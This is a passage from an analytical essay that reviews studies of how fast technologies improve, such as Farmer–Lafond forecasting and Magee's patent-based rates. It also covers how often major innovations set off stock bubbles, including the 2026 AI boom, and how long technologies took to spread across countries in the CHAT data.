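Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies from much the same database and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which became about 14 percent more expensive each year. Of the 53 that remained, 48 became cheaper by 1 to 11 percent a year. The other five were transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by 30 to 57 percent a year.

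Dropping the 13 makes sense for studying how improving technologies improve. But someone who wants to know how often technologies improve at all should use the original 66, a fifth of which showed no statistically significant progress. (Some of that fifth may have improved too erratically for a short record to show it.)

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

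y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In a random walk with drift, the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. The drift is negative if cost is falling. The effect of a bad year is permanent, whereas the more common method fits a straight line to the log costs and assumes that cost returns to the line afterward.

To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average change over the last *m* years. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

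K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because an error in the yearly rate repeats every year.

Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. One year ahead, the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(1 + 1/33), or 0.15. Twenty years ahead, it is 0.15 × √(20 + 400/33), or 0.85. Since these are errors in a logarithm, the 95 percent range runs from the median forecast divided by some factor to the median multiplied by it:

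| Years ahead | Median forecast, dollars per watt | Factor if shocks are independent | Factor if shocks come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The last column is included because real shocks seem to come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years. This makes long forecasts much less certain. If shocks were independent, solar panels would have had about a 1 percent chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Allowing for runs raises that chance to 5 percent.

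Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the forecast length, the errors followed nearly the same distribution for all 53 technologies. However, they chose the strength of the runs to match these errors, and estimates from the individual series average less than half that strength. The good fit is therefore partly a result of that choice, although a single value had to work for all twenty forecast lengths. Beyond about eleven years, progress was usually a little slower than the model predicted.

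### From thirty measured domains to 1,757

Most technologies have no such record. Christopher Magee's group at MIT spent years looking for performance series, such as watts per kilogram for electric motors, and by 2015 had improvement rates for 28 areas of technology. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that these rates were based on 71 metrics. Corn and magnetic materials brought the total to 30 areas. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides one series for each area, with 398 data points in total. The measured rates run from 1.2 percent a year for hybrid corn to 65 percent for optical telecommunications. These are continuous rates, so 65 percent almost doubles performance every year (e^0.65 = 1.92).

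The patents behind these 30 domains make up less than 15 percent of the US patent system. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee then divided 97 percent of the system into 1,757 domains and predicted an improvement rate for each, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

They define a domain as a set of inventions that serve the same function using the same branch of science. Ordinary patent classes tend to capture only the function or only the science, so the group looks for patents that belong to both a US class and an international class. If a US class contains 600 patents, an international class contains 500, and 300 are in both (invented numbers), those 300 are a good candidate for a domain.

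The prediction comes from the network of citations between patents. A patent is central if many chains of citations from older inventions to newer ones pass through it. Roughly speaking, if a patent draws directly or indirectly on 10 earlier patents, and 20 later ones draw on it, it connects 200 pairs of patents.

Raw centrality also depends on a patent's age and on how freely people in its field cite each other. To correct for this, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly reshuffled versions of the network, then ranked it against patents from the same year. A new patent has had no time to become central, so they used the centrality of the patents it cites and averaged this over the domain. Inventors in a domain with a high average are building on the main lines of earlier work, which may let them benefit from advances in many other fields.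 The researchers then used a regression on the 30 measured domains to convert the average into a yearly improvement rate for domains that nobody has measured.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, chose among several candidate predictors by cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting some cases aside, fitting the relation to the rest and predicting the ones set aside. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, had found a correlation of 0.76 between observed rates and a measure that combined the importance of a domain's patents with how soon others cited them. That correlation corresponds to 58 percent of the variance,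 so centrality was a modest improvement on the earlier measure.

Sixty-four percent still leaves room for large errors in individual domains:

| Domain | Measured rate, percent a year | Rate predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Solar panels | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Passenger aircraft | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Electronic computation | 33.0 | 102.0 |
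| Processor chips | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Optical telecommunications | 65.1 | 37.5 |

In Triulzi and Magee's full list, the predicted rate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. Since the researchers developed the method on these same domains, the other 1,727 predictions are probably less accurate.

### Most technologies improve slowly

The predicted rates range from 2 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216 percent, for "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". More than 80 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. Domains with many patents aren't much more likely to improve quickly.

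Only 18 of the 30 measured domains, or 60 percent, improve by less than 25 percent a year. If the predictions are right, technologies with good performance data improve faster than technologies in general. One would expect this selection bias if engineers and journalists are keener to chart technologies that are changing quickly.

The predictions may exaggerate this difference, because the rates a regression predicts are closer together than the true rates. If the regression explains 64 percent of the variance, its predictions have only 80 percent of the true spread (the square root of 0.64). Suppose the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve and 80 percent of the predictions are below 25 percent a year. Then about 75 percent of the true rates would be below that level, so most technologies would still be slow.

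As with the cotton gin, the share also depends on what counts as one case. Patent offices divide some fields more finely than others, so the 80 percent is a share of the entries in a classification. The entries that improve slowly may matter more or less to the economy than the fast ones.

### Where AI falls

AI depends on the fastest-improving technologies in these studies. Integrated chips, at 42 percent a year, are well above the 25 percent line, and Magee told MIT News that the domains predicted to improve even faster are mostly based on software and algorithms.

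Direct measurements of AI show even faster improvement. METR reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a 3.3-fold increase each year, or a continuous rate of 119 percent, almost twice the rate of the fastest of the 30 measured domains. A doubling every four months would be a continuous rate of 208 percent. The fastest patent domain, at 216 percent, doubles its performance about every four months if that figure is a continuous rate, or about every seven months if it is annual growth. Either way, AI's task length is growing at something like the highest rate predicted for any of the 1,757 domains.

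But a yearly percentage depends heavily on the metric. The number of pixels on a square camera sensor grows at twice the rate of the number along each side, although both describe the same sensor. Multiplying several qualities together has a similar effect, because their continuous rates add up. The metric for optical telecommunications, the fastest-improving domain measured, is bandwidth times distance, divided by cost. If each of the three improved by 22 percent a year, the combined metric would improve by about 65 percent, so the domain may rank first partly because of how its metric is built. Nobody knows whether a task that takes twice as long requires twice the ability, or much more or less. Epoch AI's general index rises by a number of points each year and has no natural percentage rate.

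The comparison is therefore decent evidence that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't reliably show how extreme AI's rate is. For electronic computation, the measured domain closest to AI, the patent method overestimated the rate threefold. The 30 measured domains also include no software, and none improved by more than 65 percent a year, so a prediction of 216 percent for a software domain extends the regression far beyond its data.

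Fast technologies are also harder to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the continuous improvement rate. If this held for a metric that doubles every seven months, *K* would be about 0.92, and a forecast for one year ahead could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction. AI task lengths may well be steadier than this, since the estimate extrapolates beyond the sample, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 84 percent. But the smooth trends of solar panels and chemicals are no reason to expect equally accurate forecasts for AI.

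### Records that stop and software without patents

Survivorship bias affects the performance records because a technology enters the database only if someone has measured it for years. A product that failed after four years could not meet Nagy and colleagues' ten-year rule. Triulzi and Magee calculate their rates only from record-breaking data points, so a technology can't get worse in their data, and one that stalls has no new points. Their series for passenger aircraft ends in 1975, a year before their patent data begin. The measured improvement of 12 percent a year therefore covers an earlier period than the patents that predict 6 percent.

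Publishers' decisions also affect the data. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series end at the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A single rate can also hide a big acceleration. For genome sequencing, Triulzi and Magee give 29 percent a year, based on seven data points from 1970 to 2004, while Farmer and Lafond's series, which starts in 2001, gives 84 percent. The two databases do agree on solar panels, at about 10 percent. A single rate can hide a jump too, as when Triulzi and Magee give 9.5 percent a year for the superconductor record, in which AI Impacts found a 140-year discontinuity. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argue that no known result establishes a statistically reliable jump in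 performance, partly because missing data points can make fast progress look like one.

Patents fill many of these gaps, but they miss secret training methods and the large amount of software that nobody patents. The patents Triulzi and Magee studied end in 2015, before modern language models existed. If unpatented software improves faster than patented software, the 1,757 domains understate how much rapid progress there is. It could also improve more slowly, but there are too few measurements of software to check.

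Singh, Triulzi and Magee also have a commercial interest in the method, because they founded a company to develop it and applied for a patent on it. An independent group could test the method by measuring improvement rates in a random sample of the 1,757 domains, preferably including several software domains, and comparing the results with the published predictions. INET Oxford, a research institute, may provide more direct data on AI. Its new programme will collect figures on how quickly AI tools improve and spread, to be published through Our World in Data.

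## Two samples of major innovations and their investment bubbles

Investors in a rapidly improving technology may still not make money. People who call AI a bubble usually cite the dot-com crash or the British railway mania, which are famous because so many investors lost money in them. To learn how often major innovations lead to bubbles, a researcher also has to count the innovations that never excited investors.

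Goldfarb and Kirsch found no earlier study that systematically compared speculative episodes with cases where speculation could have occurred but did not. So they took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from lists in the literature on long waves. Whatever the lists' faults, their compilers chose innovations for their economic importance, not for what happened to share prices. Goldfarb and Kirsch then studied how each innovation came to market, what newspapers wrote about it and who could buy shares. No single database covers the share prices of early telephone or steel companies, so they had to build some price indexes themselves.

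They call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust. They call it a bubble only if investors were foolish rather than unlucky, which they judge by looking for an influx of novices and stories that seemed to justify the prices. They also allow for differences in volatility, since a 40 percent fall may be an ordinary bad year for a new technology company but would be extraordinary for a water utility.

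The telephone shows how hard it can be to apply this definition. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for new shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company, and within months the last of them sold for $600. Two years later, an index that Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed from Boston newspapers stood at $145. It reached $296 in March 1883 and was back at about $150 by the summer of 1884. That is a boom and bust, but nobody knows who the buyers were. The early buyers were probably not novices, since even the smaller shareholders held an average of more than $1,100 of stock, three times an American worker's annual earnings.

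Goldfarb and Kirsch found a strong boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. Their basic finding, stated without a percentage, is that some major innovations set off bubbles and others did not.

### Four factors

Goldfarb and Kirsch think a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will profit from a technology, or which ones will. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) ran them to sell radio sets. Investors could bet on stations, sets or broadcasting equipment, each with its own story about how it would make money. Investors in the telephone had fewer bets to choose from once the Supreme Court had upheld Bell's patents.

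When investors disagree about which company will win a market, the whole industry can become overvalued. Suppose three companies are competing for a market that will be worth $100 billion to one of them and nothing to the others. If each company's shareholders give it a 60 percent chance of winning, the three together are valued at $180 billion. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) uses a theory of this kind to explain evidence from over a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 percent more than later outcomes justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although the innovation hurt their profits.

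Investors also need a "pure play", a company whose fortunes depend on the technology. Someone who buys Ford shares because of its electric cars is mostly investing in its other businesses. A compelling story matters too, because it draws many investors to the same idea at once. Human flight made a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, and after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. Polyester and the laser had no comparable event, and neither had an investment boom.

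The remaining factor is novice investors. During the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E\*Trade were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker. For earlier periods, Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate how many households owned shares and how many months an average worker needed to earn the price of an average share.

This explanation is partly circular, because novices and stories are both proposed causes of bubbles and part of the definition of one. If an episode must involve novices to count as a bubble, every bubble will have them, whether or not they cause anything. A fairer test is whether novices and stories are more common where prices boomed and crashed than where they did not. Goldfarb and Kirsch can run this test because they measure price swings separately, with an index they call "frothiness".

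They are also inconsistent in saying that none of their conditions is necessary or sufficient, but that a bubble requires both uncertainty and a pure play. The second claim seems right for bubbles in shares, since nobody can bid up a share that doesn't exist. Novices and stories would then affect the odds of a bubble only where both are present.

Goldfarb and Kirsch rank the innovations by how likely the four factors make a bubble, then compare the ranking with what happened. They discuss several innovations that had no bubble even though the theory predicted one. They fixed the framework before trying it on thirty more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery, so they could not adjust the factors to fit the new cases. But they had studied the dot-com boom for years, so they already knew how it ended when they judged how compelling the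 internet's story had been. The test would be stronger if the raters had read only newspapers from the time.

### One lamp, two stock markets

In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. His system then went on sale in Britain too, which lets Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the same technology in two markets. The lights amazed the public in both places, but it was unclear how anyone would profit from them. Electricity meters did not exist yet, and a company could try to make money from either lamps or power.

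Only London had a bubble. In the first five months of 1882, new British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. That May, shares in the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to who could buy shares. In Cleveland, wealthy businessmen who knew Brush or his backers financed the companies and mostly kept their shares. Before 1900, local newspapers quoted prices for only two firms in Brush's network. About forty dubious lighting companies tried to raise money in the city, apparently with little success. In London, buyers had up to two weeks to settle their trades, so they could speculate with money they did not have. New York traders had to settle the next day. The London exchange also listed much smaller companies, which even in 1914 were on average about a fifth the size of those on the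 New York Stock Exchange.

This is better evidence than the London bubble alone, but the two places differed in other ways. In Britain the Brush company sold exclusive rights to territories, and the government gave lighting stations temporary monopolies, either of which may have encouraged speculation. Goldfarb and Kirsch present the case as an illustration and warn that a single example should never convince anyone.

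### Bubbles in 73 percent of innovations

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu, Will Armstrong and Bart Devoldere tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 for bubbles in the share prices of the "parent firms" that brought them to market. They found bubbles in 37 of the 51 cases, or 73 percent. If the 51 were a random draw from all major innovations, the 95 percent confidence interval for this rate would run from about 59 to 83 percent.

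They also found that parent firms typically raised new capital during the bubble, and that their shares beat the market from the bubble's beginning to its end. But investors who bought during the bubble could still have lost money. Suppose a share goes from $100 to $300 and back to $150 while the market rises 20 percent. Someone who held it throughout is 30 percentage points ahead of the market, but someone who bought at the top has lost half their money. Parent firms may also have done better than the companies that followed them.

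| | Goldfarb and Kirsch | Sorescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 58, from 1850 to 1970 | 51, from 1825 to 2000 |
| Where they look | Shares tied closely to the innovation | Shares of parent firms |
| What counts as a bubble | Boom and bust with novices and a story | Rapid rise and later fall in price |
| How they detect it | Price indexes, newspapers and histories | Statistical tests |

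Even with perfect data, the two groups could report different bubble rates because they define bubbles differently. The Sorescu team's definition is closer to what Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust, so it could include episodes without novice investors. Bell's shares doubled and then halved, which might count as a bubble for the Sorescu team but not for Goldfarb and Kirsch.

Using parent firms' shares could push the measured rate of bubbles up or down. If a chemical company introduces a new fibre worth 5 percent of its total value and investors triple their valuation of the fibre, the company's shares rise by only 10 percent. They fall back when investors change their minds, and a test could easily miss the bubble. But if the whole company booms and crashes for some other reason, the test may wrongly attribute a bubble to the fibre. Goldfarb and Kirsch avoid both errors by requiring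 a pure play, but this rules out a bubble for any innovation sold only by diversified companies. Arc lighting raises a further problem, because it had a bubble only if London shares are counted as well as American ones.

The share of innovations with bubbles also depends on which innovations are sampled. An earlier version of the Sorescu study, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), covered only 16 innovations, described as a census of "epochal" ones from Britain and the United States. The later study found that more radical and more visible innovations had larger bubbles. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), adds that radical innovations are also more likely to have one. A stricter standard for what counts as major would therefore probably raise the share with bubbles.

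### When real progress looks like a bubble

Statistical tests have errors of their own. If *p* is the true share of innovations with bubbles, *s* the chance that a test detects a real bubble and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the reported share is

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose a test detects 90 percent of real bubbles and finds a bubble in 73 percent of innovations. The share that really had one is 80 percent if the test's false-alarm rate is 5 percent, but 58 percent if that rate is 50 percent.

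False alarms can be very common when a technology is spreading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, examined a popular method, the PSY test, which searches for periods when prices grow explosively instead of wandering at random. In their model, the logarithm of a share's justified price is its log dividend plus a constant plus a technology term:

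T_t = δ_(t+1) + ρδ_(t+2) + ρ²δ_(t+3) + …

Each δ is the extra dividend growth that the technology will bring in a future year, and ρ, about 0.97, discounts later years. As long as the extra growth still lies ahead, each year brings it one step closer, so

T_(t+1) = T_t / ρ

The technology term therefore grows by about 3 percent a year. In the same model, a speculative bubble, the part of the price that people pay only because they hope to resell, is expected to grow at exactly that rate, so the two can't be distinguished from prices alone at this stage. In simulations with no bubble, the PSY test detected one in 93 to 100 percent of samples, depending on the price measure, when it should have done so in 5 percent. This result shows how large *f* can get, but it doesn't show that Sorescu and colleagues' 73 percent is too high, because they don't cite the papers that introduced this test.

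Chen and colleagues estimate the part of stock prices that productivity, spending on information technology and patents can explain, then test the rest for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, this removed what looked like a false alarm in May 1996 and left a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, the test found no explosive growth in the overall index, although Tesla and Apple still showed signs of it.

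This is weak evidence against an AI bubble. If enthusiastic investors fund data centres, the spending counts as information technology investment, which the adjustment treats as a reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can inflate their measures in this way. They think the dot-com result holds despite this problem, while the AI result only limits how large a bubble could be. Their data also end before the biggest AI share sales.

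### The four factors in the AI boom

Goldfarb saw a bubble forming in machine learning when the book came out in 2019, and gave self-driving cars as an example in Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*. Seven years later, investors were putting far more money into AI. Goldfarb may still be right, but the four factors are of little use for predicting when prices will fall.

In June 2026 Goldfarb and Kirsch applied their ideas to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought the AI developer xAI in February. *SpaceX’s Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that investors valued SpaceX at about $2 trillion within days of its first public share sale. The research firm Morningstar valued the rockets and satellite internet at about $780 billion, which leaves about $1.2 trillion for AI. That is more than 370 times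 the AI division's yearly revenue at its first-quarter rate, and the division was losing money.

The story behind this price is that SpaceX will run AI data centres in orbit, starting in 2028. Goldfarb expects the date to slip and investors to move on to another story. Kirsch describes SpaceX as the first new AI lab whose shares the public can buy, so AI has also gained something like a pure play. But Goldfarb and Kirsch do not call it a bubble. They recommend recording the underlying bet and watching whether the evidence for it grows.

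Until then, the leading AI labs had been more like Brush's companies in Cleveland, because they sold their shares privately. By the end of the year the market looked more like London. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on public sale in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is a much purer bet on AI than a company that also builds rockets, and Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory implies that the public sale of such shares makes a bubble more likely. But finding out whether the buyers are novices would take data on the shareholders, because high prices don't show who is buying.

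Others doubt that AI should count as one case. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) divides it into layers such as chips, data centres, model developers and applications, and describes "localized bubble dynamics" within a real technological revolution. The chipmaker Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, so real sales support its share price. Wang and Chen are more worried about private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits. As with the cotton gin, the answer depends on the unit of analysis. However, they base their verdict on their reading of published figures, and they mostly propose tests for each layer rather than run them.

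Opinion was still divided in late 2026 on whether AI was a bubble. Landymore describes a weeks-long selloff in technology shares and cites estimates of AI infrastructure spending as high as $800 billion a year. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said, "It's already a bubble." In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Paul Krugman was unsure, while Jared Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly. The journalist Derek Thompson had become less confident that there was a bubble because AI revenue was surging along with the spending, whereas in earlier booms revenue had usually come too late.

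### A crash in prices and a failed technology

Bernstein's two opinions are compatible because a bubble depends on what investors paid for a technology, not on whether it works. RCA shares peaked at $568 in September 1929 and cost $15 in 1932, but people kept listening to the radio. British railway shares had fallen 85 percent on average by January 1850, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*, but the railways still helped bring decades of prosperity.

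Investors can also lose money without misjudging the technology's usefulness. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroads borrowed heavily to build more track than the country needed at the time, which led to the panic of 1873. It also describes a possible future in which AI makes its users more productive, but competition keeps AI companies from earning enough to repay their investors. The technology itself can also fail, as when railways made many canals redundant.

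The two samples can't show how often a bubble is followed by such a failure, because lists of major innovations leave out most of the flops. The 73 percent is the share of major innovations that had bubbles, not the share of bubbles that formed around major innovations. Treating an AI bubble as evidence about AI's importance would also require knowing how often technologies that flopped had bubbles. If that was also 73 percent, a bubble would be no evidence either way.

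A crash can still affect how a technology develops. After the London bubble, Parliament passed a restrictive lighting law with the gas companies' support, and Goldfarb and Kirsch think the law helped keep London dark into the 1890s while Paris and New York had electric light. The Sorescu team also found a benefit of bubbles. The capital firms raised during them was associated with faster growth in public awareness of the innovation, even after prices fell. If AI progress follows spending, as Wright's law implies, a crash that halted data centre construction would slow that progress even if the technology had done everything its developers promised.

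## Two centuries of technology adoption across countries

A technology's effects depend on when it reaches people and how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades. To measure how long adoption took for earlier technologies, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn built the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. It covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years, ending in 2003 (Comin and Hobijn, *The CHAT Dataset*, 2009).

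CHAT grew out of a smaller collection, Comin and Hobijn's *HCCTA Data*. An early draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) used that collection to study 19 types of technology in 21 industrialised countries. Adding poorer countries was a big improvement, because a sample of rich countries leaves out most of the places where technologies arrive late.

The records come from existing compilations. Brian Mitchell's historical statistics supply most of the figures on ships, railways and telegrams, while the tractor figures come from the UN's food agency and the cotton spindle figures from an old trade bulletin. The coverage is uneven, with health care accounting for 44 of the 104 measures, including caesarean sections, lung transplants and the share of tonsil operations done without a hospital stay. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, supplies 41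 of those 44. Another ten measures count ships in various ways. An average over the whole dataset would therefore give a lot of weight to hospitals in rich countries, and would give electricity the same weight as hernia surgery. Comin and Hobijn made the list as broad as possible and left users to pick a suitable part of it.

### Having a technology and using it a lot

Researchers traditionally measured the spread of a technology by the share of potential users who had adopted it, such as the share of farmers who planted hybrid corn. This share usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that calculating it takes detailed surveys, which exist for few technologies and countries. The measure also counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology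 or all of them do.

Most of CHAT instead counts machines, users or output, which researchers then divide by population or GDP. For bank cards, the figure combines two things:

card payments per person = share of people with a card × payments per cardholder

A country averages 10 card payments per person a year if 20 percent of people have cards and use them 50 times each, or if 50 percent have cards and use them 20 times each. We can't tell these cases apart from the national average, but it does measure the country's intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology once it has arrived.

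How intensively a country uses a technology can matter more than whether it has the technology at all. Around 1910, cotton mills in many countries had the same kinds of spindles and looms, but differences in how intensively they used them accounted for most of the gap in productivity. Intensity also has no natural ceiling, unlike the share of people who own a technology, since people who already have a payment card can keep making more payments. When researchers fitted S-curves to 3,921 usable series from an early version of CHAT, the curve fit 53 percent of them poorly.

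### Years behind the United States

Tonnes of steel and numbers of telephones are hard to compare, so Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito converted them into years. A country's usage lag for a technology is the number of years since the United States last used it as intensively as the country does now.

Suppose the United States had 80 telephones per 1,000 people in 1910 and 130 in 1920, and another country reached 80 in 1950 and 130 in 1970. That country's usage lag was 40 years in 1950 and 50 years in 1970. The lag grew even though the country had many more telephones, because it took 20 years to make a gain that took the United States 10.

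In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. In 2002, Spain was 13 years behind the United States in personal computers. Comin and Mestieri report that, across ten technologies, usage lags were often as long as lags in income per person, and that countries far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in others.

The measure becomes misleading when Americans abandon a technology. Once they send fewer telegrams each year, a country that has barely started sending them may match a recent American figure and appear almost level with the United States. The researchers therefore calculated usage lags only for periods when a technology was still at the cutting edge.

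A usage lag also doesn't show why a country is behind. Electricity might have come late to Uruguay, or it might have come early and spread thinly.

### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn tried to separate late arrival from low use. Many records begin years after a technology arrived, so they estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the shape of the usage series.

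In their model, a technology is a stream of improved versions, such as better and better steamships. Each new version adds to productivity, but it adds less when people already have many others to choose from. Use therefore grows quickly after a technology arrives and more slowly later. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a later draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, fit this curve:

m = a + y + bt + c[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7h]

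Here *m* is the logarithm of use in year *t*, *y* is the logarithm of GDP, *h* is the logarithm of GDP per person, and *T* is the year of adoption. The 0.3 and 0.7 come from earlier research on prices and wages. The method then has four steps:

1. Fit the curve to American data, which Comin and Hobijn consider the most reliable, to estimate the trend *b* and the strength of the curvature *c*.
2. Assume that *b* and *c* are the same in every country.
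3. For each other country, find the *a* and *T* that bring the curve closest to its data.
4. Subtract the year of invention from *T* to get the adoption lag.

Step 3 can separate arrival from use because *a* and *T* change the curve differently. A higher *a* lifts the whole curve without making it steeper, while a later *T* makes it steeper at any given date because the logarithmic term grows at a rate of 0.3*c* / (*t* − *T*). If 0.3*c* is 1, that term adds 10 percent a year to use ten years after adoption and 2.5 percent after forty.

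Comin and Hobijn date the steamship to an American patent of 1788. Their estimated adoption years for steam and motor ships are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so the lags run from 25 to 171 years. The method assumes that every version of the technology reaches a country with the same delay, so each estimate summarises the country's whole data series rather than marking the year a steamship first entered its fleet. The fitted curve matches Japan's data badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

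The estimates become very fragile when the records start late. If 0.3*c* is 1, the curved term adds 1 percent a year 100 years after adoption and 0.83 percent a year after 120 years, a difference that ordinary fluctuations easily hide. Comin and Hobijn had more than ten yearly figures for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and got plausible, precise estimates for 836 of them. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

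Discarding the impossible dates is sensible, but it may raise the average lag, because an equally large error toward a later date can look plausible and stay in the data. Comin and Hobijn identify another bias, which makes poor countries look faster to adopt than they were. Estimates are often missing for old technologies in those countries, where the delays tended to be longest.

### Newer technologies arrive sooner

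*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The 2008 draft put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, so some very long delays pull the average up. Half the countries took about a century or more to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, a decline that began long before computers.

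Part of the decline in adoption lags among recent technologies comes from censoring, because the data stop before the slowest countries can appear. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten yearly figures, and their series end in 2003, so a country could enter the internet sample only if its records began by 1993. Because they date the internet's invention to 1983, no country in the sample could have a lag of more than ten years, however late most of the world came online.

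This can't explain the whole trend. The decline is about as steep among technologies invented before 1950, which were early enough for the data to capture late adopters. Cars, for example, could have shown lags of more than a century but averaged less than 40 years. The evidence that lags shortened between the steamship and the car is much stronger than the evidence that they kept shortening at the same pace up to the internet.

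### Arrival converged while use diverged

With a larger sample of 25 technologies in 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average lag of 42 years. They also compared 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Their trend lines imply these typical values for technologies invented at the start and end of the period:

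| Year of invention | Western lag, years | Lag elsewhere, years | Intensity of use elsewhere, percent of Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55 |
| 1983 | 11 | 14 | 24 |

The gap in arrival times shrank from 42 years to about 3, while the proportional gap in intensity of use more than doubled. The intensity figures are adjusted for income differences, so they are not simple ratios of, say, telephones per person.

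The lags for 1983 are censored in the same way as before. Intensity also falls less steadily with invention date than a trend line implies. Averaged across all countries, including Western ones, intensity was at least 63 percent of the Western level for all seven technologies invented before 1860. It was only 27 percent for cars but 55 percent for personal computers, invented almost ninety years later. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860 but found that a steady decline fits somewhat better. Even so, the year of invention accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West.

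This divergence is compatible with an earlier finding of convergence. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4 percent a year. That paper followed each technology as it aged, whereas Comin and Mestieri compared old technologies with new ones. Suppose two countries differ only in that one adopted a technology 20 years ago and the other 10 years ago. With 0.3*c* at 1, the earlier adopter uses twice as much. Fifty years later, it uses only 17 percent more (70/60), because the effect of adopting late shrinks over time. A difference in *a* does not shrink, and these lasting differences grew from the older technologies to the newer ones.

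Trends in technology adoption may have had a large effect on incomes. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using Comin and Mestieri's adoption trends reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. In the model, the late arrival of technologies caused half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, but without the growing gap in how intensively countries used them, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. The model doesn't explain why intensity diverged, and it treats the 25 technologies as representative of all technologies.

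### Newer and older collections

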